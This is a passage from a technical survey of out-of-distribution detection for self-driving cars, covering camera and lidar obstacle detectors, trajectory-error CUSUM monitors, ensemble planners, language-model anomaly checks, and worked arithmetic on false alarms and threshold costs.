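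All distance methods depend on the features. A network trained only to separate roads from cars may discard the details that distinguish a crate from a road, so the features of the two end up close together. Fog can instead move a whole familiar scene away from the training data. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) report that the Mahalanobis score had an area of 55.0 percent on LostAndFound but 20.9 percent on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles.

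### Rebuilding the scene

Reconstruction methods look for parts of an image that a model of normal driving cannot reproduce. In one version, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and a second network generates a street scene from the labels alone. If the first network labels a crate as road, the second generates empty road in its place, and the crate shows up as a difference between the generated image and the camera image.

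The painted scene also differs from the original in harmless ways, such as a red car instead of a blue one or a slightly brighter street. Later methods therefore compare the two images by their features rather than their colours, or reconstruct only the road surface. These methods are slow because they label, paint and compare in sequence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer approach that uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to the input, uses the model to restore it and measures the error.

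Other generative methods estimate a probability density p(x) for the training data and flag inputs where it is low. They can wrongly flag rare examples of familiar data, which also get a low density. Shoeb and colleagues also cite generative models that were trained on one image dataset but gave higher likelihoods to images from a different one. A likelihood ratio, which compares the density under a model of familiar data with the density under a model of outliers, reduces this problem but requires some idea of what outliers look like.

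### Training on stand-in outliers

Outlier exposure trains a network on examples of unfamiliar objects. Engineers cut objects such as animals or furniture out of a general image collection like COCO and paste them into street scenes. They then train the network to assign those pixels uncertain predictions, low logits or high energy. They hope the network will respond in the same way to objects that were not in its training data.

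Shoeb and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without objects from COCO and scored both versions by softmax entropy. Adding the objects raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 42.7 to 81.5 percent on SegmentMeIfYouCan and from 36.9 to 85.4 percent on LostAndFound, where FPR95 fell from 14.9 to 1.2 percent. It also reduced accuracy on the known classes, measured as the overlap between predicted and correct regions, by about two percentage points. Since known objects are far more common than unknown ones, that loss could matter more on the road than the gain.

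Some methods avoid the loss by freezing the original network and training a separate module beside it. The car then has two outputs that can conflict. Zhao and colleagues point out that the module may flag a region where the original network has labelled no object, and the planner has to select which output to use.

### Pixels that no mask claims

Pixel-by-pixel scores tend to be high along the edges of ordinary objects, where two classes meet, which causes many false alarms (Li, Kang and colleagues, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, 2025). Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former work with whole regions instead. They output a fixed number of masks, often 100, each with a strength m_i at every pixel and a probability p_i(k) for each class k.

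RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses these masks to find pixels that no known class claims. It adds up the support for each class and then combines the classes:

q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) m_i

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

The tanh function limits how much any one class can contribute. If a road pixel is covered only by a mask of strength 1 that has a 98 percent probability of being road, its score is −0.75. A crate pixel that no mask covers firmly might have a total support of 0.1 and a score of −0.10. The higher score marks the crate as less familiar. But if the road mask covers the crate just as strongly as the road, both get the same score.

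An obstacle can also appear as a hole in the road mask. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, fill in the outline of the road mask and treat the gaps inside it as candidates. They then use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to compare each candidate with descriptions of the 19 known classes, and discard any candidate that matches one above 80 percent. CLIP's percentages also come from a softmax, so a crate could match "car" because the other descriptions fit worse. Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" lets the crate match one of those instead. The method needs no retraining, but Yan and Elger found by inspection that their network's 20th mask was the road, and another network would need a new inspection.

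Processing time is a further obstacle. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) report in *LARAD* that RbA takes 0.18 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. A car at 120 km/h travels about 6 metres in that time.

### Features from large pretrained models

PixOOD takes its features from DINOv2, a model trained without class labels on a large and varied image collection. Nothing in that training pushes the model to discard the details that distinguish a crate from a road. DINOv2 may well have been trained on many pictures of crates, in which case the crate is unfamiliar only to the driving network, whose output the car needs to check.

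Varghese and colleagues use SAM 2, a general segmentation model, without extra training. They give it three points on the road in front of the car, two higher points that are not on the road, and a box around the lower 70 percent of the image. Pixels that SAM 2 does not confidently include in the road get a high score. On LostAndFound the area depended heavily on these prompts, rising from 4.5 percent with one point to 24.5 percent with all five points and 71.1 percent with the box added.

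This method raised false alarms for manhole covers, lane markings and the car's own bonnet. To remove the flat ones, Varghese and colleagues estimate depth from the image and discard any candidate at almost the same depth as a ring of road around it. They also discard regions smaller than 200 pixels. With the camera described earlier, this size limit would remove a half-metre crate until the car was within about 59 metres, but a car at 120 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop.

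### How results change between benchmarks

The table gives the precision-recall area and FPR95, in percent, for some of the detectors that Shoeb and colleagues compared.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Stand-in outliers | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles: area / FPR95 | LostAndFound: area / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several networks | No | 1.1 / 77.2 | 2.9 / 82.0 |
| Dropout | Repeated runs | No | 4.9 / 50.3 | 36.8 / 35.6 |
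| Maximum softmax | Top class probability | No | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| Embedding Density | Density of features | No | 0.8 / 46.4 | 61.7 / 10.4 |
| JSRNet | Reconstruction of the road | No | 28.1 / 28.9 | 74.2 / 6.6 |
| Maximized Entropy | Softmax entropy | Yes | 85.1 / 0.8 | 77.9 / 9.7 |
| PixOOD | Distance and class score | No | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
| RbA | Unclaimed pixels | Yes | 95.1 / 0.08 | 79.3 / 22.6 |

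RbA leads on the first benchmark, but on the second its area falls by 16 points and its FPR95 rises from 0.08 to 22.6 percent. In an image with 500,000 road pixels, the number wrongly flagged would rise from 400 to about 113,000. The obstacles in LostAndFound, the second benchmark, are probably harder for RbA. At least 5 percent of their pixels must have scored about as low as ordinary road, so a threshold that catches 95 percent of them also flags a lot of road. A change of scenery is an unlikely explanation, since LostAndFound looks more like Cityscapes than the first benchmark does.

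RbA's object-level F1 was almost the same on both benchmarks, at 57.4 and 59.3 percent, so with the right threshold it can do about as well on LostAndFound as on the other. The benchmark sets that threshold using the correct labels, which engineers will rarely have in large numbers for the obstacles a car meets. A threshold tuned on one set of obstacles may be badly wrong for the next, even on roads that look familiar.

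Embedding Density and JSRNet showed the opposite pattern, doing much better on LostAndFound than on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Both model normal appearance using Cityscapes. They probably did poorly on SegmentMeIfYouCan because the entire road looks abnormal at night or in snow, so an obstacle no longer stands out. ATTA tries to separate changes that affect the whole image, such as bad weather, from unknown objects. It first checks for such a change and adapts the network to it, then searches for unknown objects. This nearly doubles the processing time.

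The newest camera results also vary by dataset. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan track with anomalies anywhere in the scene, Mu and colleagues' LARAD has an area of 96.6 percent and an FPR95 of 2.5 percent, compared with 68.9 and 54.3 percent for PixOOD. On a differently filtered version of LostAndFound, PixOOD does much better, with 93.6 and 0.5 percent compared with 77.8 and 11.6 percent for LARAD. LARAD relies on the layout of the scene, which Mu and colleagues say makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

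Road-obstacle benchmarks also count only pixels on the road. De Martino and colleagues measured the effect of this with a small version of PixOOD on LostAndFound. Within the road area, it had a precision-recall area of 87.5 percent and an FPR95 of 1.8 percent. Over the full image, the figures were 0.2 and 70.5 percent. The full-image figures may understate the detector's performance, because Zhao and colleagues describe the roadside in LostAndFound as unannotated, and some of the objects flagged there may really be unfamiliar. Still, a car that uses such a detector needs another network to find the road first, and the detector will not score any obstacle that this network excludes from the road.

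De Martino and colleagues also raised the detector's speed on an embedded computer from 4 to 75 images a second. They did so with images 640 pixels wide, but measured the accuracy above with images 2,048 pixels wide. The speed and accuracy results are therefore for different configurations, and a crate covers only about a tenth as many pixels in the smaller images.

### The dispute over stand-in outliers

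Critics of outlier exposure argue that a detector may learn to recognise the stand-in objects used in training rather than unfamiliar objects in general. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still OOD once the network has trained on it. They also excluded Fishyscapes Static, a popular test set, from their survey because its makers pasted foreign objects into street scenes, much as engineers do in outlier exposure. A detector could score well on that test set by recognising signs of pasting.

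Mu and colleagues similarly object that networks trained on pasted objects learn to look for unusual textures. Such a network may ignore a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the middle of the lane because its texture is familiar. The team built about 6,000 training images by moving objects that already appear in Cityscapes onto the road. Adding these to two existing sets of artificial anomalies raised the area under the curve on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real images, from 92.1 to 94.1 percent. LARAD still raised false alarms, flagging a carriage and some distant mountains.

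The stand-ins may not need to resemble the obstacles a car will meet, because the network may learn from them a general concept of an object on the road, which would apply equally to a crate. The large gains in Shoeb and colleagues' experiment support this, but their two benchmarks contain only 31 and seven kinds of obstacle, too few to establish how far the concept extends. Exposure also does not guarantee good detection. PEBAL, a detector that combines it with energy, had an area of just 5.0 percent on SegmentMeIfYouCan.

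RbA's drop on LostAndFound does not settle whether exposure to stand-ins helps. Exposure did help on SegmentMeIfYouCan, where RbA without stand-ins had an area of 87.9 percent and an FPR95 of 3.3 percent. Shoeb and colleagues list no LostAndFound result for RbA without stand-ins, so it is unclear whether exposure caused the drop. PixOOD uses no stand-ins and had the highest area of the published detectors that Shoeb and colleagues ranked on LostAndFound, so a detector can do well without them. But PixOOD also uses a different pretrained model from RbA, which may account for its lead.

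### Lidar and 3D detection

Lidar adds the shape and position of an object and works in the dark, but it takes few measurements. A lidar with a beam every 0.2 degrees in both directions would place eight or nine points on a half-metre crate at 50 metres and about two at 100 metres. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network with a fixed list of classes labelling an armchair on the road as road.

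Detectors that draw 3D boxes around objects face the same problem, and researchers long lacked real data to test them. Early studies inserted simulated objects into real scans. In their review, Li, Kang and colleagues report the objection that such objects can differ from real ones in brightness and may lack natural gaps where something blocks the laser. A detector could respond to those flaws instead of the object. Later work used rare classes in real datasets, such as construction vehicles, as the unknowns, but these are poor substitutes for unexpected objects such as a fallen ladder.

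*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a dataset of real road hazards, recorded with a lidar and eight cameras. Its 72 driving sequences include hazards such as buckets, chairs and surfboards (*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). Early results on it were very poor. With one common network, dropout had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.17 percent, and an ensemble had 6.9 percent. The ensemble was the best of the simple scores on this dataset, although it was among the worst on camera images. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, criticise the dataset for its simple scenes, few hazards and a sensor resolution very different from that of other datasets. Their detector, LIDO, models the features of each known class and reaches 27.5 percent on the validation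 data.

Li, Xiang and colleagues reached 61.3 percent on STU's separate test set, more than ten times the previous best. They create stand-in outliers by raising patches of road into smooth, random bumps. The points that annotators left outside the known classes are less suitable as outliers because most belong to a few repetitive things, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, which a detector can memorise. Their method also corrects the bias a network develops towards roads and buildings because those classes supply most of the points in a scan.

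Cameras can help lidar-based systems detect unfamiliar objects. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds image features from eight cameras to LIDO's lidar features and limits the change to 10 percent of the original feature's size. On the validation data, the area rises to 35.7 percent and FPR95 falls from 34.9 to 10.6 percent. Without the limit, the area drops to 18.4 percent and FPR95 rises to 77.8 percent.

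The images contribute less than one might infer from these figures. Zhang and colleagues had also retrained the lidar part, which brought the area to 30.0 percent before they added any images. When they gave the finished system images from another part of the same drive, the area fell only to 35.0 percent. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on the cameras having the hazard in view.

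An FPR95 of 10.6 percent also means many false alarms, because hazards are so sparse. Only 87,499 of the 194 million points in the test were hazards, or 0.045 percent. To catch 95 percent of them, ReinSeg also flags 20.6 million ordinary points, which is about 10,500 per scan, or roughly 250 for each hazard point it catches. Zhang and colleagues scored only points between 2.5 and 50 metres from the car. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at 88 km/h or less, even if it reacts instantly, so the test does not cover the distance at which a car on a motorway would have to detect the crate.

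## Detecting unfamiliar traffic behaviour and unreliable driving plans

Suppose a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. A camera network recognises the officer as a person and the signal as a traffic light, so a detector that checks the image for unfamiliar objects will flag nothing. But the situation is unfamiliar if the training data has no examples of a person overruling a signal. A car that obeys the light will stop and hold up the traffic behind it. If the officer is instead holding traffic back at a green light, the same car may drive into the junction.

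Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, mention two documented failures of this kind, one involving a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and the other a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. Hodge and colleagues argue that OOD detection has to cover interactions between road users and unsafe predictions or plans, as well as raw sensor data.

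### Adding up prediction errors

A car can compare each forecast of another vehicle's movement with the path that vehicle took. The usual measure is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. If other cars follow an officer's signal through a red light, a model that expected them to stop will make large errors.

One large error proves little, because ordinary traffic also produces some. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time:

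S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(g(ε_t) / f(ε_t)))

Here ε_t is the error at step t, f is the probability density of errors in familiar driving and g is the density in unfamiliar driving. The logarithm is positive when an error is more typical of unfamiliar driving. S_t cannot fall below zero, so a long uneventful drive does not delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold b.

Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and average 1 metre in familiar driving and 2 metres in unfamiliar driving. The logarithm is then 4ε − 6. In the run below, the threshold is 5 and the driving becomes unfamiliar at step 4.

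| Step | Error (metres) | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | +2.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | +0.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 2.2 | +2.8 | 7.6 (alarm) |

A simpler rule that flagged any error above 2 metres would have detected the change at step 5, but it would also flag 2.3 percent of familiar errors. At ten errors a second, that is a false alarm about every four seconds.

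Raising CUSUM's threshold, b, makes false alarms much rarer but adds little delay to detection. If the errors are independent and both densities are correct, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to b. Doubling b from 5 to 10 raises this minimum average from 148 steps to about 22,000, or from 15 seconds to 37 minutes at ten errors a second. The detection delay rises from roughly three steps to five.

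In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to the errors of trajectory-prediction models. They focused on what they call deceptive scenes, in which nearby vehicles change their behaviour so slightly that their movements stay within normal variation.

The method lags because it can calculate an error only after the other vehicle has moved. An error averaged over a three-second forecast is available only three seconds after the forecast is made, and a car at 120 km/h covers 100 metres in that time. Shorter forecasts reduce the lag but give errors less time to grow. The method also depends on another road user behaving unexpectedly first, so there may be no errors to add up if the car is at the front of the queue when the officer starts waving.

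### Errors in easy and difficult traffic

The range of prediction errors that counts as normal changes over a journey. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors in three real driving datasets fall into two groups, which they call low-risk and high-risk modes. The high-risk mode made up 5.9 percent of errors for one prediction model on motorways and 42.3 percent for another in dense city traffic. A threshold strict enough for the motorway would cause constant false alarms in the city.

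This version of CUSUM first works out which mode most probably produced each new error. It keeps a separate running total and threshold for each mode, and adjusts each threshold to the spread of that mode's last 50 errors. In simulated error sequences where the modes persisted for a while before switching, this cut the average detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8. The calculation took 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble of prediction models.

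Guo and Su also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With one of the prediction models, the two-mode method reached 0.93, compared with 0.87 for ordinary CUSUM. Its area under the precision-recall curve was only 11 percent, compared with 5 percent for ordinary CUSUM. When unfamiliar moments are rare, AUROC can be high even if most alarms are false.

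These results are also close to a best case, because in most of the experiments the detector was given the distribution of errors in the unfamiliar scenes in advance. In a separate comparison, removing this information raised the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.895. Delays in steps are also hard to translate into road safety, because the length of a step depends on how often the software makes comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, a delay of 11.2 steps lasts 1.1 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 37 metres. At two a second, the delay lasts 5.6 seconds and the car travels 187 metres.

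A follow-up by Guo and Su (2026), *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also detect a change in how often the modes alternate. Its FPR95 was 24 percent on motorways, 31 percent in mixed city traffic and 39 percent in dense, unstructured traffic, compared with 36, 43 and 51 percent for the two-mode method. The new method produces fewer false alarms, but still many in every setting.

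In both papers, Guo and Su tested the detectors on altered recordings of trajectories, not on real unfamiliar events. They altered the trajectories using a technique designed to mislead prediction models while keeping the motion physically plausible. In the follow-up, shifts averaging half a metre raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The detectors monitor this error, so the tests measure how quickly they detect a rise in it. The tests do not establish that a real event, such as an officer in the road, would raise the error in time.

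### Planners that disagree

A car can also check its own plan before carrying it out. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models on recordings of expert driving. Each model q_k gives the likelihood that an expert in scene x would follow plan y. The measure of unfamiliarity is how much the models disagree:

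u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]

The same models can help choose a safer plan. Filos and colleagues call this robust imitative planning. In its most cautious form, the car picks the plan with the best worst-case score:

y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts arrives at one. Three models give driving straight ahead log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −9, and give following the curve −4, −4 and −5. Going straight has the higher average, at −3.7 compared with −4.3, but following the curve has the better worst case, at −5 compared with −9. The variance is 14.2 for going straight and 0.2 for the curve, so a threshold between the two would flag only the plan to go straight.

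Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of tests in the CARLA driving simulator. The planners trained in one simulated town and were then tested on roundabouts, hills and unusually angled turns, which that town did not have. The worst-case planner completed 42 percent of the roundabout trials without an infraction, compared with 20 percent for a planner using a single model of the same type. On hills the figures were 87.5 and 70 percent, and on unusual turns 87 and 74 percent. Another planner, Learning by Cheating, had scored nearly 100 percent on an established CARLA test in a second town but scored only 8 percent at the roundabouts. The established test allowed training on the same scenarios it used for evaluation.

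Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models gives warning of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The variance between models was a useful signal, but the likelihood from a single model was not. Four seconds would be enough for a car braking at 6 metres per second squared to stop from 50 km/h, which takes 2.3 seconds, but not from 120 km/h, which takes 5.6 seconds.

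They also built a version that asks an expert for a demonstration when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from it. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, although learning new situations can make such a system forget old ones. Later monitors combine uncertainty about the plan with other signals. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, describe one called REDOUBT that also checks whether the model's internal features have shifted from familiar ones.

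Like ensembles of image networks, the models can all make the same mistake, such as setting off at a green light while a police officer holds up a hand to stop traffic. Training them on different random samples of the same recordings, as Filos and colleagues did, does not add any examples of officers stopping traffic.

### A quick comparison, then a slower judgement

A language model may already have learned from general text that a police officer can overrule a traffic light, but using that knowledge quickly enough is difficult. Sinha and colleagues divide the task into a check that runs continuously and a slower assessment that runs only when the check detects something odd.

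An object detector first turns the camera image into short descriptions, such as an object and where it is. A language model converts the descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. The car stores the embeddings e_i of scenes in which it has driven reliably and scores a new scene e by its similarity to the closest one:

s(e) = −max_i (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)

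A higher score means a less familiar scene. The threshold is set so that 95 percent of the stored scenes would score below it when each is compared with the others. If a new scene scores above the threshold, a larger language model assesses whether it is dangerous and chooses whether to continue or use one of several prepared responses.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first step on CARLA scenes based on documented failures. The table gives some of their results in percent and includes the Mahalanobis distance as an example of a conventional detector.

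| Method | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Features of the car's object detector | 40 | 13 |
| MPNet embedding | Text | 69 | 5 |
| Mistral embedding | Text | 95 | 5 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | Text | 74 | 19 |
| GPT-4V, with reasoning | Image | 89 | 10 |
| CLIP embedding | Image | 86 | 5 |
| CLIP embedding, unfamiliar routes | Image | 99 | 57 |

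Embeddings from Mistral, a fairly small model, did better than direct answers from the much larger GPT-4, probably in part because they were compared with a record of normal driving. But the test favoured the text embeddings. The object detector made mistakes on simulated images, so Sinha and colleagues used correct object lists for the embeddings, whereas GPT-4 apparently had to use the detector's output. A list with only "person, traffic light, car" would also leave out the officer's role, whichever model used it.

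The last row shows how much the false alarm rate depends on which scenes are stored. When the stored scenes came only from routes that never passed the anomalies, CLIP flagged 57 percent of normal scenes on a new route as unfamiliar because of small visual differences. Even a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce one false flag every two seconds, on average, in a car that checks ten scenes a second.

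The models differed far more in delay than in accuracy. On a small onboard computer, detecting objects and calculating an MPNet embedding took about 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 2 metres. The Mistral embedding alone took 0.32 seconds (11 metres). Asking a remote model to reason took an average of 3.1 seconds (103 metres) with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds (629 metres) with GPT-4. A car that kept its speed for 3.1 seconds and then braked for the crate would have to detect it about 196 metres away.

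Sinha and colleagues therefore make the planner allow for the wait. After the alarm, it follows a path that keeps every prepared response possible until an answer is due, which generally means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing area the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23 percent of flights, and one that looked for a recovery path only after the danger was confirmed did so in 15 percent.

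The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the assumed time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. Both remote models took longer than that on average in the hardware tests. The drone was also flying at only about 2.5 metres a second, so it travelled a much shorter distance while waiting than a car on a motorway would.

A language model's answer can be wrong as well as late. Given text descriptions of anomalies facing an air taxi, GPT-4 with reasoning recognised 89 percent of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm for 10 percent of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, it was faster but recognised only 65 percent of the dangerous ones. More capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so these accuracy figures are dated, but a newer model must still answer early enough for the car to act.

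### Models that go straight from images to a path

An end-to-end driving model may not produce a list of objects for the car to describe or check. Wang and colleagues trace the field's move from software that works in stages to end-to-end models, and then to vision-language-action models, which combine driving with the general knowledge of a vision-language model. A vision-language-action model can write out its reasoning before it acts, which Wang and colleagues discuss as a way to keep its decisions in line with traffic rules. But this text is another output of the same model, so the model could write that it will stop for an officer and still plan a path that doesn't stop.

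One option is to check the model's plans separately. *AutoAgent0* (2026) places a rule-based verifier after an end-to-end planner and gives the verifier extra evidence from separate perception tools. If no proposed path passes, a second component drafts and revises a recovery path. The verifier can reject a path into an obstacle that the planner ignored, but its rules need exceptions. For example, a rule against crossing on red would reject the correct path when a police officer waves the car through.

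Another option is to read the model's internal features. Many end-to-end models keep separate sets of features for other road users, the car's own plan and the map. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give each feature vector a risk score ℓ_n, using weights learned from recorded failures, and combine the N scores:

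g = log((1/N) Σ_n exp(ℓ_n))

This keeps one dangerous element's high score from being lost in a crowded scene. If 99 elements score 0 and one pedestrian scores 8, the plain average is 0.08, but g is 3.4.

Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. They tested it on simulated routes not used in training. For the DriveTransformer model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a score based on how much the car's recent plans and controls had changed. With false alarms limited to 5 percent of frames, the monitor caught 49.7 percent of the failures and the simpler score caught 50.5 percent.

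The average warning time was 0.70 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. Half the failures came without any warning, so the average for those caught was about 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels just under 20 metres in that time and needs 16 metres to stop under firm braking. In town, it could therefore stop after a typical successful warning if it reacted almost at once. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for these figures using the test routes, so it might perform worse on new roads.

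A monitor may not need access to the driving model's internal features. Advani and colleagues trained monitors to predict when VAD, another end-to-end model, would plan a path that averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's. A monitor using VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868. One using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. The same was true when the researchers defined failure by closeness to other road users or contact with the road edge.

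This casts some doubt on why Liang and colleagues' monitor did well. They mainly compared it with scores calculated from plans and predicted traffic, not with a monitor trained on those same outputs, so its advantage may come from learning from failures. But the two studies used different tests. Advani and colleagues used recorded drives from nuScenes, a dataset in which the car's own motion predicts unusually well where it will go next. Their result may not apply to simulated driving, where the model's mistakes change what happens.

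### Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure

Many detector tests don't measure whether the car drives badly. A benchmark presented at AST 2026, a software-testing conference, compared nine widely used image detectors on simulated and real driving images. It used unfamiliar images generated automatically with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Detectors based on distance from the training data did best overall, closely followed by those based on probability density. Methods that reconstruct the image or use generative adversarial networks were less reliable.

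The benchmark scored detectors on whether they could tell altered images from normal ones. A detector that flags every rainy image would do well on the rain test even if the car drove safely in all of them. These results also provide little evidence about how detectors would handle the officer at the red light, because that image is misleading without being altered.

Advani and colleagues tested how well unfamiliarity predicts failure in LaneSegNet, a model that maps lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were more than half a metre off on average. The best unfamiliarity score predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.729. A monitor trained on examples of failure did better, reaching 0.780 using internal features and 0.825 using only the lanes that LaneSegNet had drawn.

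A monitor trained on failures needs examples of what it is meant to predict, so rare cases are again a problem. *EvoEye* (2026) addresses this by using the current monitor to choose which driving scenarios to run next, so that new data targets its weaknesses. This is more efficient than collecting runs at random, but the monitor still learns only from scenarios someone can generate. If none of them includes an officer overruling a traffic signal, an unfamiliarity score may be the only warning.

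## Missed hazards, false alarms and the choice of threshold

Every detector described so far gives a scene a score, and engineers must choose the threshold above which the car reacts. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. Even a tiny false alarm rate matters, because the detector runs many times a second and the scene is almost always harmless.

### Why nearly every flag is false

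Suppose a detector makes 10 checks a second and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of familiar scenes. It makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises about 36 false flags. If the car meets one unfamiliar hazard every 100 hours and the detector has a 95 percent chance of flagging it, 100 hours of driving produce about 3,600 false flags and an average of 0.95 correct ones, so about 1 flag in 3,800 is correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

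P(hazard | flag) = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of checks in which a hazard is present (1 in 3.6 million), R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would hardly help, because only about 1 flag in 3,600 would be real. For half the flags to be real, F would have to fall to about 1 in 3.8 million. The best FPR95 in the earlier table of camera detectors was 0.08 percent, which means that 1 in 1,250 familiar pixels was wrongly flagged.

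The example is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes the hazard is visible in only one check. A crate that stays in view for five seconds gets 50 checks and about 47 flags, so about 1 flag in 77 would be real. The car would still have to handle 3,600 false flags for every crate.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to react only after several consecutive flags. If false flags were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.1 percent of 0.1 percent, or one in a million. The car would then have a false alarm about every 28 hours instead of every 100 seconds.

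But consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false flag has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The 36 false flags an hour then come in about 3.6 runs, averaging 10 flags each, and many of those runs last longer than a short wait. The table compares the two cases for a car at 120 km/h.

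| Flags required in a row | Distance covered while waiting | False alarms per hour, independent flags | False alarms per hour, correlated flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 36 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3 m | 0.036 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7 m | 0.00004 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 30 m | almost none | 1.4 |
| 18 | 57 m | almost none | 0.6 |
| 57 | 187 m | almost none | 0.01 |

A car that first flags a crate at 150 metres can travel another 57 metres before it must brake. Waiting for 18 flags uses up that distance and still leaves 60 false alarms for every real hazard. Reducing this to one false alarm per hazard takes 57 flags, by which time the car has passed the crate's position.

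Requiring a long unbroken run of flags can also miss a real hazard. If the detector flags the crate in 95 percent of frames, independently, it flags all of the first 18 only 40 percent of the time. Requiring only 15 flags out of 18 raises the chance of detection in those frames to 99 percent but also causes more false alarms. Misses are probably correlated too, since a crate that blends into the road in one frame tends to do so in the next. The cumulative-sum rule described earlier has a similar weakness because its guarantee against false alarms assumes independent errors.

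### The cost of each mistake

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. With one hazard per 100 hours, the expected cost of 100 hours of driving at threshold t is

C(t) = M(1 − R(t)) + B·N·F(t)

where M is the cost of a missed hazard, B is the cost of braking for nothing and N is the number of checks, 3.6 million. The next table uses the detector from the first example and an invented stricter setting, with a false positive rate of 0.001 percent and a recall of 60 percent. It treats every false flag as a separate braking, and costs are in units of B.

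| Setting | Needless brakings | Hazards missed | Cost if M = 1,000 B | Cost if M = 100,000 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 3,600 | 0.05 | 3,650 | 8,600 |
| Strict threshold | 36 | 0.40 | 436 | 40,036 |
| No detector | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The loose setting is worse than having no detector if a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, but it is by far the best option if a missed hazard is 100,000 times as bad. The two thresholds are equally good when the ratio is about 10,000.

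The harm done by a missed hazard or a false alarm varies. Easing off the accelerator for a shadow does almost no harm, while an emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. At 120 km/h, a following driver who brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later needs a gap of 50 metres to avoid a collision. A car can therefore use a low threshold for slowing gently and a much higher one for braking hard. Needless braking also does more harm as it becomes more common, because drivers start to ignore the system or switch it off.

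Engineers rarely know R(t) for the hazards that matter, because good results on one set of obstacles may not carry over to another, as with RbA. *Monitizer* (2024) describes a tool for designing and comparing monitors with this problem in mind.

### Teslas that braked for nothing

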